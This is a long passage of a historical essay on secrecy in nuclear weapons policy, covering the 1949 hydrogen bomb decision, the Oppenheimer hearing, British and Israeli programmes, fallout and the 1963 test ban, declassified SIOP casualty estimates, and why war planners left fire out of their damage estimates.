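Before Truman read any of this, a senator had already revealed the secret on television. On 1 November, Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a member of McMahon's committee, took part in a televised debate on whether the atomic programme was too secret. Johnson favoured the strictest secrecy. Asked why the government should not declassify its work on reactors, he replied that the real "top secret" was a superbomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that American scientists were anxious to tell the whole world about it. Wellerstein, who has read the transcript, thinks Johnson was rambling in an attempt to win the argument and had not planned the leak.

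Few people noticed the story until the *Washington Post* put it on the front page on 18 November. *Time* reported that amateur physicists in Washington had begun trying to work out how a bomb could be a thousand times more powerful. They estimated that the Hiroshima bomb had released up to a tenth of the energy in its explosive, so greater efficiency alone could not explain the increase.

Truman was furious. According to Lilienthal's diary, Truman later told him that they could have re-examined the question quietly without Johnson's remark, but that people were now so excited that he had no alternative but to go ahead. Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced the decision. This may be too strong, because Truman was explaining himself to an official whose advice he was rejecting, and he was under other pressure. The Joint Chiefs wanted the weapon, and the commission had warned him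 that McMahon's committee was preparing to act. Wellerstein also reports that Congress and the public strongly favoured the bomb, so publicity does not seem to have helped its opponents.

The public had heard about the weapon's power, but not about the advisory committee's report or the warning about the atmosphere. The commission had told Truman that without an early statement from him, the country would argue from conjecture and leaks. Meanwhile, scientists outside the debate were discussing arms control. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) for 30 November carried a proposal that the United States stop offering its control plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and return to the ideas of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. That same month, Smyth was urging Truman to reopen negotiations. The two efforts might have strengthened each other, but Smyth's advice was secret.

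Truman referred the decision on the hydrogen bomb to a committee of Acheson, now secretary of state, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, and Lilienthal. On 31 January 1950 they recommended that he proceed, and Lilienthal explained his doubts. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the question, later recalled that the meeting lasted seven minutes and that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Truman ordered a review of the nation's "objectives in peace and war" in the light of Soviet atomic weapons only after he had decided, that same day, to pursue the bomb. The review led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

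In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman told the public only that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A secret directive, which Wellerstein quotes, barred officials from releasing further information without the president's approval. Within weeks the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing an article on the bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the *Bulletin* itself voluntarily held back on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s because its editors feared encouraging the arms race.

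Congress was not well informed either. Roebke describes a 1951 meeting at which members of the Joint Committee complained that Defence Secretary George Marshall had refused to tell them how many nuclear weapons the country had. The committee's job was to oversee the programme, and its members had a legal right to ask.

Officials kept the advisory committee's report secret until 1974. The following year Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, compared the Soviet and American test dates in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct, because the United States could have waited without falling dangerously behind. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.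 Both could be right, since restraint may have been safe for the United States even if it changed nothing in Moscow. But York was writing with hindsight, and no one can know what Americans would have chosen in 1949 if they could have read the annexes alongside McMahon's reply.

### Removing an adviser

In December 1953 the commission, which Strauss now chaired, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. A three-man board heard the case in private the next spring. It found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Time's *A Matter of Character* quoted the majority's conclusion that opposition to the hydrogen bomb, with Oppenheimer as its most effective voice, had delayed the weapon and affected the country's security "whatever the motivation".

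Oppenheimer's confidential advice became evidence against him. In an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the board's lawyer asked whether the 1949 annex had said that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer agreed that it had. American magazine readers could therefore see that statement, as part of the case against him, 20 years before the government released the annex.

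The commissioners upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire. The majority based its decision on his character and associations rather than his views on the bomb. It had some grounds, because in 1943 he had lied to a security officer to protect a friend who had passed on a request to supply information to the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) considered the hearing fair, and noted that he had four lawyers and could cross-examine every witness. But his lawyers had no clearances and had to leave the room during secret testimony, while the board's lawyer could stay.

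Smyth cast the only vote in Oppenheimer's favour. His dissent, in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Smyth, 1954), calls the security system "nothing to worship". The system existed to prevent sabotage and protect secrets, and years of surveillance had produced no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed one. Senator Johnson had revealed a secret on television, yet the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1950) still listed him as a member the following year. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a senator answers to voters while an adviser serves at an agency's discretion, but it does show that an agency could use its control over access to punish someone who had kept its secrets.

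The government published an edited transcript of J. Robert Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 and the full text in 2014. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* cites scholars who found that the testimony kept secret for 60 years tended to exonerate him. The energy secretary vacated the decision to revoke his clearance in 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* page. Other advisers plausibly learned from the case to keep their moral objections to themselves, but this is hard to confirm because advisers rarely leave a record of deciding not to object.

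### Britain and Israel

The American debate was broad compared with those in other early nuclear states. Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947, at a meeting of six ministers whom Prime Minister Clement Attlee had picked. Attlee left out the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and the trade minister, Stafford Cripps, who had both objected to the cost of an earlier stage of the project. The full cabinet never discussed the decision. Parliament heard about it in May 1948, when the defence minister mentioned atomic weapons in a brief answer to a question. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952.

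Margaret Gowing, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, found in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that the decision to build an atomic bomb came less from an immediate threat than from an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have one. American secrecy also contributed. The Atomic Energy Act had ended the wartime exchange of nuclear information, and British ministers felt they could not rely on Washington. The ministers at the meeting largely shared these assumptions, and the colleagues most likely to challenge the expense were absent.

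Consulting more people might not have stopped Britain's atomic bomb project. Winston Churchill's government took the decision to build a hydrogen bomb to the full cabinet in July 1954, announced it the following February, and won the debate in the House of Commons. This wider group also chose to build the weapon, although by then Britain already had atomic bombs, and refusing would have meant giving up a position it had paid for.

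Israel has kept the existence of its nuclear weapons officially secret, a policy known as opacity. It built a reactor at Dimona with French help in the late 1950s. After American officials discovered the site in 1960, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told parliament that it was for peaceful purposes. Israeli governments have since repeated that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and military censors have stopped Israeli journalists from stating as fact that the country has them. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

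There are serious arguments for Israel's policy of opacity beyond its own national interest. An undeclared arsenal puts less public pressure on neighbouring governments to build their own, and it spared the United States an open confrontation with an ally over the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Avner Cohen, who reconstructed the programme in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), accepts that the policy served Israel well but argues that it is incompatible with democratic debate. He relied heavily on American archives and interviews because most Israeli files remain closed. Historians have not been able to read any Israeli equivalent of the 1949 annexes, if one was ever written.

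### Fallout reaches the public

Officials had much less control over the debate about nuclear testing, because radioactive fallout crossed borders and anyone with the right instruments could measure it. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Fallout reached more than 200 Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that some people had received unexpected radiation but that there were no burns, though many of the islanders soon developed them.

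The Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat, returned home in mid-March 1954 with 23 sick men and a deck covered in radioactive ash. A Japanese newspaper broke the story two days later, and one of the crew died that September. Japanese chemists found a rare form of uranium in the ash, which was evidence of the bomb's secret design. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project, used Japanese measurements to work out that much of the explosion's energy had come from splitting ordinary uranium, and he published the result in 1955. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not issue its own account of how far the fallout had spread until February 1955, almost a year after the explosion.

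Government scientists were also studying the wider danger. From 1953 the commission secretly collected human bones from several continents to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. From 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis collected children's milk teeth, eventually some 300,000, and published results showing that strontium-90 was rising.

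Speaking out still carried risks. *Experiment in Annihilation*, about the hydrogen bomb and its tests, was written under a false name in 1954 because its author feared the anti-communist campaigns of the time. Tegmark republished it in 2016. Even so, tens of millions of Japanese signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and in 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from thousands of scientists in dozens of countries. They argued about the health of people everywhere, including the unborn, and governments had to answer them in public.

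The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in 1958. They resumed within a few years, but in August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), gives public protest much of the credit. The superpowers' fear after the Cuban missile crisis also contributed, as did their leaders' hope that a ban would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. Protest probably best explains why the treaty focused on the tests that spread fallout. But the treaty also needed agreement from the Soviet government, which was under far less domestic pressure.

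The treaty did not limit nuclear arsenals. Testing continued underground, and the American stockpile grew until 1967, when it exceeded 31,000 warheads. People outside government could measure strontium in milk and teeth, but they had no comparable way to learn how their leaders planned to use those warheads in a war.

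## What declassified war plans show about expected deaths

The American plan for using those warheads was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which took effect in April 1961. The government has never released any version of it, so historians have reconstructed it from briefings, official histories and memoranda. Many of these became public because the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, spent decades requesting them and appealing refusals. Some of the documents give the number of people officials expected to kill.

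### How planners built the SIOP

In the 1950s each American command planned its own nuclear strikes, so two commands might plan to hit the same airfield. President Eisenhower asked for a study of which kind of retaliation would deter best, and in February 1960 he approved its recommendation, an "optimum mix" of military targets and cities. General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, then led a joint staff in Nebraska that turned this into a war plan within about four months.

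In September 1961, General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed President Kennedy on the US nuclear war plan. According to the text of the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), the planners started with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. Many of these stood close together, so 1,060 aiming points covered them all, and roughly four in five were military. With enough warning, 2,244 bombers and missiles would deliver 3,267 weapons. With only 15 minutes' warning, the force on alert could launch 1,685.

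The president could order the attack in retaliation, or first if he had warning of a Soviet strike. The plan had 14 options, but they differed mainly in how much time the forces had to prepare. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that the SIOP was "designed for execution as a whole" and that leaving out part of it would carry grave risks. He conceded that Kennedy could order the forces not to attack cities directly. But so many military targets lay near cities, and fallout would spread so far, that this had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

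The target list treated the communist countries as one enemy. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2018) reports that the commandant of the Marine Corps objected because the plan did not distinguish between countries that were at war with the United States and countries that were not. A war over Berlin could therefore have destroyed Chinese cities even if China had stayed out of it.

### How damage goals multiplied the weapons

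Some weapons would fail or miss, so the planners assigned several weapons to many of the aiming points. The Joint Chiefs wanted at least a 75 per cent chance that a weapon would reach each target, and the planners achieved an average of 85 per cent. For the next plan, SIOP-63, the Chiefs asked for a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites such as bomber bases.

Goals this high require several weapons per target. Suppose each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of arriving and destroying its target, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* weapons succeeds is 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84 per cent for two weapons, 94 per cent for three and 97 per cent for four. A goal of 90 per cent therefore takes three weapons, and 95 per cent takes four. Most of the time the extra weapon would hit a target already in ruins, but it would still add to the fallout. Burr notes that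 the rules of SIOP-62 would have required three 80-kiloton bombs for a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed.

Historians call this overkill, and some insiders used the same word. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy on the planning staff, recalling that the Air Force men "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough". Johnson thought they wanted prestige and a larger budget. He came from a rival service, but Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, also thought the damage goals might be excessive.

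The planners had good reason to set high goals, since one surviving Soviet bomber could destroy an American city. But the Joint Chiefs did not expect the plan to prevent that. In June 1961 they estimated that even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of the targets from which the Soviet Union could strike back.

The goals rose again in the guidance for SIOP-64, which the Joint Staff reviewed in June 1964. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) describes the review and confirms a required damage expectancy of 95 per cent for the most important nuclear targets. By then the president could choose among five attack options and leave out China or some Eastern European states. The largest option, for retaliation, combined military targets with cities. It was meant to destroy the Soviet Union as a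 "viable" society, and the Joint Staff thought that wrecking 70 per cent of industrial floor space would be enough.

China was a harder problem for the planners because 84 per cent of its people lived in the countryside. Killing 30 per cent of the population, or 212 million people, would have taken what the Joint Staff called an "exorbitant weight of effort". It proposed a lower goal of 30 cities, 30 per cent of the urban population and half the industrial floor space, and judged that after these losses China "would no longer be a viable nation". It also raised the possibility of measuring success mainly by population loss and paying less attention to factories. Researchers do not know whether the planners adopted this idea.

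The reviewers treated deaths as a measure of how well an attack would work, and they did not estimate how many people the whole plan would kill. This is probably the clearest example of extreme national framing in the released papers. It does not prove that secrecy caused the framing, because a staff assigned to plan the defeat of two countries would have thought in these terms anyway. But because of secrecy, nobody outside had to hear the phrase "viable society" and decide whether they agreed with the goal.

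### Who could see the plan

The planners created a special category, Extremely Sensitive Information, to keep the SIOP from people who already held top secret clearances. As far as Burr knows, no newspaper mentioned the plan by name until December 1973. He thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the whole plan, which may be a stack of computer printouts listing when each bomber and missile should arrive. A president could hardly have judged the policy from such a document. Civilians needed an honest summary, and they depended on the military to write it.

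Civilian officials were not always told about the war plans. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war analyst who advised the Pentagon in 1961, recalled that officers were instructed not to mention the plans' parent document to civilians in the defence secretary's office. According to a State Department summary, Kennedy's naval aide recorded that Lemnitzer had told the president he could not carry out the SIOP without consulting the Defense Department. Military officers also had trouble getting information. A month before the Joint Chiefs approved the first plan, the U.S. Navy complained in a memorandum, *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP* (1960), that information was available only in fragments, although Navy submarines and carriers would help carry out the plan.

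An episode from 1961 supports the claim that secrecy makes insiders' knowledge worse. The Navy tested SIOP-62 in a war game that civilian organisations helped run. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that General Power rejected the Navy's conclusions as unrealistic and complained that outsiders might have learned the weaknesses of American forces. He stopped his own staff's hand-played war games and had the information destroyed. The Navy was confident that nothing had leaked, but the Joint Chiefs still barred civilian contractors from games of current plans. The evaluation that Power's staff eventually completed was much more modest than they had intended.

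Power's concern was legitimate in principle, because an enemy could have used a list of weaknesses to defeat the attack. But he had also written the plan being tested, and the security rules let him shut down the evaluation.

### How many people the Joint Chiefs expected to kill

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) describes drafting a question for the Joint Chiefs about how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the Chiefs carried out their plans for general war. The White House sent it in Kennedy's name in the spring of 1961. Ellsberg expected the Chiefs to have no answer, which would have embarrassed them and helped the defence secretary change the plans.

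They answered within about a week. A White House official showed Ellsberg a graph on which deaths began at 275 million and rose to 325 million after six months. Ellsberg then drafted a second question about the rest of the world. The reply, a table, added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, up to 100 million from fallout in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries nearby, such as Finland, Austria, Afghanistan, India and Japan. Ellsberg gives the total as roughly 600 million.

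Nobody has found either sheet. Burr, who directs the National Security Archive's work on nuclear history, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the documentary record is elusive, although many Pentagon files from the early 1960s remain unprocessed and the sheets may still turn up. Burr (2023) compares the missing figures with the estimate that survives. For now, the missing figures depend on the memory of one man, who published them decades later as a committed opponent of nuclear weapons.

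The surviving estimate is in a report on Berlin that the Joint Chiefs sent to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in June 1961. The Archive's blog, Unredacted, published the figures after officials declassified the report in 2011. An attack by the full force would kill 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, a total of 212 million. The alert force alone would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties. The blog gives the Soviet deaths as 54 per cent of the population, but 108 million out of a population of 217 million is 50 per cent.

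A third figure comes from Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), which reported that a full attack would have killed 285 million people and injured 40 million more. In 1981, as a doctoral student, Kaplan had taken notes on an admiral's papers that the Navy had just opened and would soon reclassify.

About 3.07 billion people were alive in 1961, which gives the following shares.

| Estimate | Where the deaths would occur | Deaths | Share of humanity | Basis |
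| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | Soviet Union and China | 212 million | 7% | Declassified report |
| Kaplan | Soviet Union and China | 285 million | 9% | Notes on papers later reclassified |
| Ellsberg, first sheet | Soviet Union and China | 275 million, rising to 325 million | 9% to 11% | Memory |
| Ellsberg, both sheets | Also Eastern Europe, Western Europe and neutral neighbours | About 600 million | 20% | Memory |

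Most of the gap between Ellsberg's figure of 600 million deaths and the declassified figure of 212 million comes from countries that the declassified figure leaves out. For the Soviet Union and China alone, Ellsberg's numbers are 30 to 53 per cent higher. Delayed deaths from injuries and fallout can't explain all of this difference, because even the starting point of his graph is 63 million above the declassified total.

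Kaplan's notes make Ellsberg's first sheet more credible because they come from a different set of papers, and their figure of 285 million killed is close to the starting point of Ellsberg's graph. Kaplan's figures for killed and injured also add up to exactly 325 million, the graph's final figure. This may be a coincidence, or the Joint Chiefs may have assumed that the injured would die within six months.

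The second sheet is harder to believe, at least for Eastern Europe. About 100 million people lived in the Soviet Union's European satellites in 1961, so Ellsberg's figure implies that nearly all of them would have died. The Joint Chiefs' June report gives 2.6 million casualties for Poland, which had some 30 million people. That figure may omit fallout from strikes on neighbouring countries, or weapons outside the SIOP, but such omissions seem unlikely to explain so large a difference. Ellsberg may have misremembered the column, or the table may have used very different assumptions.

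A now-public report shows that the Joint Chiefs expected 212 million deaths in two countries, one of which might not have been in the war. The case against the plan can rest on that estimate. The real number would probably have been higher, because the planners counted mainly deaths from blast and left out fire, and nobody yet knew what smoke from burning cities might do to the climate.

### The Net Evaluation Subcommittee

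Presidents also received yearly estimates from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small secret body attached to the National Security Council. Its staff imagined a war with the Soviet Union and calculated the losses on both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) publishes summaries for 1957 to 1963, which took more than 12 years to obtain.

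In the 1958 study, Soviet weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans. The American reply killed 71 million people in the communist countries at once and 196 million within a month. The staff still concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. Gerard Smith, a State Department official, raised questions about morality and excessive destruction. Eisenhower thought the level of destruction about right, but said there was "a human limit" to what people could endure and saw no need to destroy the Soviet Union completely. Worried about going too far, he ordered the targeting study that produced the optimum mix, which led to a plan that, by one account, later frightened him badly. Only a very small group worked on the targeting study. It was so secret that even the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission and the head of civil defence, who were regular members of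 the subcommittee, had no part in it.

At Kennedy's first briefing, on 20 July 1961 during the Berlin crisis, the staff described a Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that would kill between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. The American reply would kill 67 million people in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China within a month. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, remembered Kennedy telling him "And we call ourselves the human race" after such a briefing, probably this one.

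Kennedy told those present to keep the meeting secret. Five days later he spoke on television about Berlin and asked for money for fallout shelters. He said shelter could save families the blast and fire did not reach, which was true, but he gave no estimate of how many Americans would die anyway. *Look* magazine reported on the briefing in November, and Kennedy's staff wrote him a rebuttal. Substantially fewer people attended the next year's briefing.

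In September 1963 the subcommittee's director told Kennedy that the United States could not avoid unacceptable damage, even by striking first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a stalemate. But the SIOP still included pre-emptive options, and McNamara had the subcommittee abolished soon after it produced a report he disliked.

Partial disclosure has caused confusion. In a 1994 article for The American Prospect, James Galbraith read the sketchy notes of the July 1961 meeting as evidence that the military had planned a surprise attack on the Soviet Union for 1963. The Archive's researchers think he mistook a study of a Soviet attack for an American war plan, but they could show this only after more of the papers were released.

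### Britain's secret estimate

After the Castle Bravo test showed how far fallout could travel, the British government asked a group under William Strath, a senior civil servant, to work out what hydrogen bombs would do to Britain. The Strath Report of March 1955 estimated that ten bombs of ten megatons each would kill 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, together almost a third of the population. It warned that survivors would face contaminated food and water, and that military commanders might have to take over local government. Historians could not read the report until 2002.

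The Soviet Union would probably have gained little from the report's main conclusion, since Soviet planners knew far more than Strath about their own bombs. British voters lacked the estimate, though they were paying for a hydrogen bomb and might have wanted to compare the cost of shelters. The government admitted in its 1957 defence white paper that there was "at present no means of providing adequate protection" for the population, but the public still did not know how many deaths it expected.

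### What allies and neutrals knew

Officials also expected deaths in countries that had no say in American policy. The planners set limits on how much radiation could fall on friendly and neutral areas, and planned to explode many weapons in the air to reduce fallout. According to Lemnitzer's briefing, the satellites were to be spared as far as possible to avoid alienating "potentially friendly populations". Burr reports that, according to the official history of SIOP-62, the strikes would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits. According to the later history, the plan stayed within those limits, but this assumed that one weapon would reach each target, and the planners had assigned several weapons to many targets. Neither calculation included fallout from Soviet weapons.

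Allied governments learned part of this in secret. In May 1962 McNamara told NATO ministers in Athens that Europe might lose 115 million people if Soviet forces attacked cities as well as military targets. *Fatalities 1966 Targets 1967*, an American table, projects between 35 and 99 million West European deaths in a war that the United States began. These figures apparently describe Soviet retaliation, so they neither confirm nor refute Ellsberg's account of deaths from American fallout.

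European voters had not been told how many deaths were expected, and neutral countries had no seat at the Athens meeting. Nothing in the released papers suggests that Washington warned Finland, although by Ellsberg's account fallout from American weapons would have wiped it out. Even Japan, an ally, could not have read the general war plan for its region, the Pacific Command's *CINCPAC Operation Plan No. 1-61* (1961), which is marked "not releasable to foreign nationals". If the Finnish government had known the estimate, it could have protested, built more shelters or asked the Americans to change how they would attack Leningrad, though this might have achieved nothing.

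### Did the public already know?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that everybody knew a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), made into a Hollywood film two years later, fallout kills the entire human race, a worse outcome than in any of the secret studies. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee held public hearings on an imaginary Soviet attack and heard that about 50 million Americans would die, the same figure as in the secret study of 1958. Kennedy said on television in July 1963 that a nuclear war could kill "more than 300 million Americans, Europeans, and Russians" within an hour. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for Congress, included a public summary of the executive branch's classified estimates.

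Despite the secrecy, Americans who wanted a rough estimate of deaths in a nuclear war could find one, and it was about right. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) attributes the long classification of the casualty studies to the scale of the deaths, but Kennedy's speech suggests that officials did not always consider a huge number too shocking to publish.

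The reply works less well for the policy choices behind the expected deaths. A reader of *On the Beach* could not have learned that the United States planned to attack China in a war China had not joined, or that the first plan had no good way of attacking only part of its target list. The reader also could not have known about secret 1964 instructions that let commanders strike the whole communist bloc if a Soviet attack killed the president or cut him off. President Johnson did not allow commanders to leave China out until 1968, years after American officials had recognised that China and the Soviet Union were enemies. Voters could have formed an opinion on these policies without knowing the specific targets. The deterrence argument for secrecy is weak here too, since a government that wants to frighten an enemy has little reason to hide how much damage it would do.

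Whether public debate would have changed the plan is much less certain. Eisenhower, Kennedy and McNamara all knew roughly what the SIOP would do and disliked it, yet they made only minor changes to it. In 1969 its smallest option still used about 1,750 weapons. Richard Nixon was appalled when he learned of the scale of the attacks, and his administration began a sustained search for smaller ones before most of the public had heard of the SIOP. If presidents could not get the plan they wanted, that was partly because of the Strategic Air Command's power inside the government. Publicity might have weakened that power by winning allies in Congress for the plan's critics in the Army, the Navy and the White House, but no one tried it.

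People outside government eventually built their own tools. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, calculated the results of various attacks on the United States, and reported that this had previously been possible only within a mostly classified government domain. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, later modelled an American attack on Russia's nuclear forces in *Attacking Russia's Nuclear Forces*, but had to approximate the SIOP option because the real one was secret. Official estimates from the 1980s onwards remain almost entirely classified, and Burr could not establish whether the government still makes them.

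## Why war planners left fire out of their damage estimates

The planners who set the damage goals for the SIOP counted blast and mostly ignored fire. They knew that nuclear weapons start fires, because fire had burned out the centre of Hiroshima. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, asked in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) why they left it out for half a century. Eden worked from archives, unclassified government reports, interviews, and documents released under the Freedom of Information Act (Burr, *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, 2004).

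The case bears on the claim that secrecy makes insiders' knowledge worse. If Eden is right about the physics, well-funded experts with exclusive access to data made a very large error in their damage estimates for decades. But she attributes the error to how organisations choose which problems to solve, and that could happen in an organisation without secrets.

### From many fires to one

*City on Fire* (Eden, 2004), an article drawn from the book, uses the example of a 300-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Isegoria's *City on fire* (2004) reproduces Eden's explanation that more than 95 per cent of the energy first appears as intense light. The surrounding air absorbs this light and becomes a fireball over a mile wide, which compresses the air around it into a blast wave. Strong winds follow the wave and push over what it has weakened. Engineers measure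 blast by overpressure, the rise in air pressure above its normal level of 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi).

The fireball gives off enough heat to ignite paper, curtains and furniture miles away. The blast then starts more fires by breaking gas lines, stoves and electrical circuits.

An ordinary city fire spreads from one place, and most people can escape it. Brode, Larson and colleagues point out in *Fire Airblast and Underground Effects from Nuclear Explosions* (1981) that the Great Fire of London in 1666 destroyed 13,000 homes but killed very few people. A nuclear bomb lights fires over many square miles almost at once. The air above the whole area heats and rises, and cooler air rushes in from the edges. Brode and colleagues thought these winds could exceed 200 miles an hour. The wind flattens the flames and carries burning debris into buildings not yet on fire, until the separate fires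 merge into a mass fire. Basements give little protection, because people in them die of heat and carbon monoxide.

As bombs become more powerful, the distance at which they can start fires grows faster than the distance at which their blast does damage. The distance at which blast reaches a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy. Heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the distance at which it can light paper grows with the square root of the energy, if one ignores absorption by the air. A bomb 20 times as powerful as Hiroshima's therefore has 2.7 times the blast radius but up to 4.5 times the ignition radius. Much of the early data came from Hiroshima, which was a poor guide to the effects of the more powerful weapons in later arsenals.

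### A bomb over the Pentagon

In Eden's example, the bomb explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. Lefkowitz, in *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, quotes her account of the effects. Seven-tenths of a mile away, at a shopping and office complex, the light melts asphalt within half a second. At the airport, 1.6 miles away, the flash is more than 3,000 times brighter than a desert sun at noon, and the tyres of parked aircraft catch fire. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire covers everything within a radius of 3.5 to 4.6 miles, an area of about 40 to 65 square miles, and almost nobody inside it survives. By comparison, the firestorm that British bombers started in Hamburg in 1943 burned out a little over five square miles.

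The area a planner would attribute to blast depends on how much damage counts as destruction. *The Effects of Nuclear War* lists blast effects by distance for a one-megaton bomb that explodes at 8,000 feet. Multiplying its distances by 0.67, the cube root of 0.3, gives the distances for a 300-kiloton bomb.

| Effect of a 300-kiloton bomb | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
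| Blast collapses most factories (10 psi) | 2.0 | 13 |
| Blast destroys typical houses (5 psi) | 2.9 | 27 |
| Blast strips the walls from steel-framed buildings (3 psi) | 3.9 | 49 |
| Mass fire, in Eden's example | 3.5 to 4.6 | 40 to 65 |

The fire covers three to five times the area in which blast collapses factories, but only about one and a half to two and a half times the area in which blast destroys houses. It may be no larger than the 3 psi zone, but many more people in that zone would survive if there were no fire. The comparison overstates the reach of blast, because the converted figures assume an explosion at about 5,400 feet, and blast from a bomb at 1,500 feet would not reach as far.

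Burr quotes Eden's "very conservative estimate" that fire doubles the damage, which fits the table well. Eden also cites a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that researched weapons effects, which put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage. Fire would then cover 4 to 25 times the area, but the Washington example reaches a factor of four only if planners count no blast damage less severe than a collapsed factory.

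### How many weapons fire would have saved

*Whole World on Fire*, a summary from CISAC, the Stanford centre where Eden worked, states that the government built far more warheads than its own war plans required. A target spread across a city needs half as many bombs if each one destroys twice the area.

The calculation is less simple for the whole plan, because fire does nothing to help a missile reach its target. If each weapon has a 60 per cent chance of success, as in the earlier example, a 90 per cent chance of destroying the target requires three weapons. Suppose that the 60 per cent combines a 75 per cent chance of arriving with an 80 per cent chance that blast then destroys the target. If fire made destruction certain whenever a weapon arrived, two would be enough. Counting fire would not reduce the number of weapons needed against missile silos and runways, which don't burn.

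Defence Secretary Thomas Gates noticed the problem while planners were preparing the first SIOP. In November 1960 his military assistant told General Power that considering only blast had perhaps increased weapons requirements "unrealistically". The arsenal might not have been smaller even if Power had agreed, because the planning staff could have used spare weapons on additional targets, and presidents and Congress also bought missiles to keep ahead of the Soviet Union.

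Leaving out fire made the casualty estimates too low. It could also mislead anyone who had to judge whether a "limited" strike near a city would stay limited.

### How planners came to count only blast

American air officers entered the Second World War with a doctrine of precision bombing, which meant hitting a particular factory or rail yard hard enough to stop it working. They could estimate what high explosive would do to a building more confidently than where a fire would spread. The doctrine survived the war, even though American bombers had burned down much of Tokyo and dozens of other Japanese cities.

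According to Eden, the Air Force's analysts carried this way of thinking into the nuclear age as a "blast damage frame". Her definition of an organisational frame, quoted in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006), covers "what counts as problems, how problems are represented", the strategies people use and the solutions they will accept. For these analysts, the problem was how much pressure it would take to break a specific structure.

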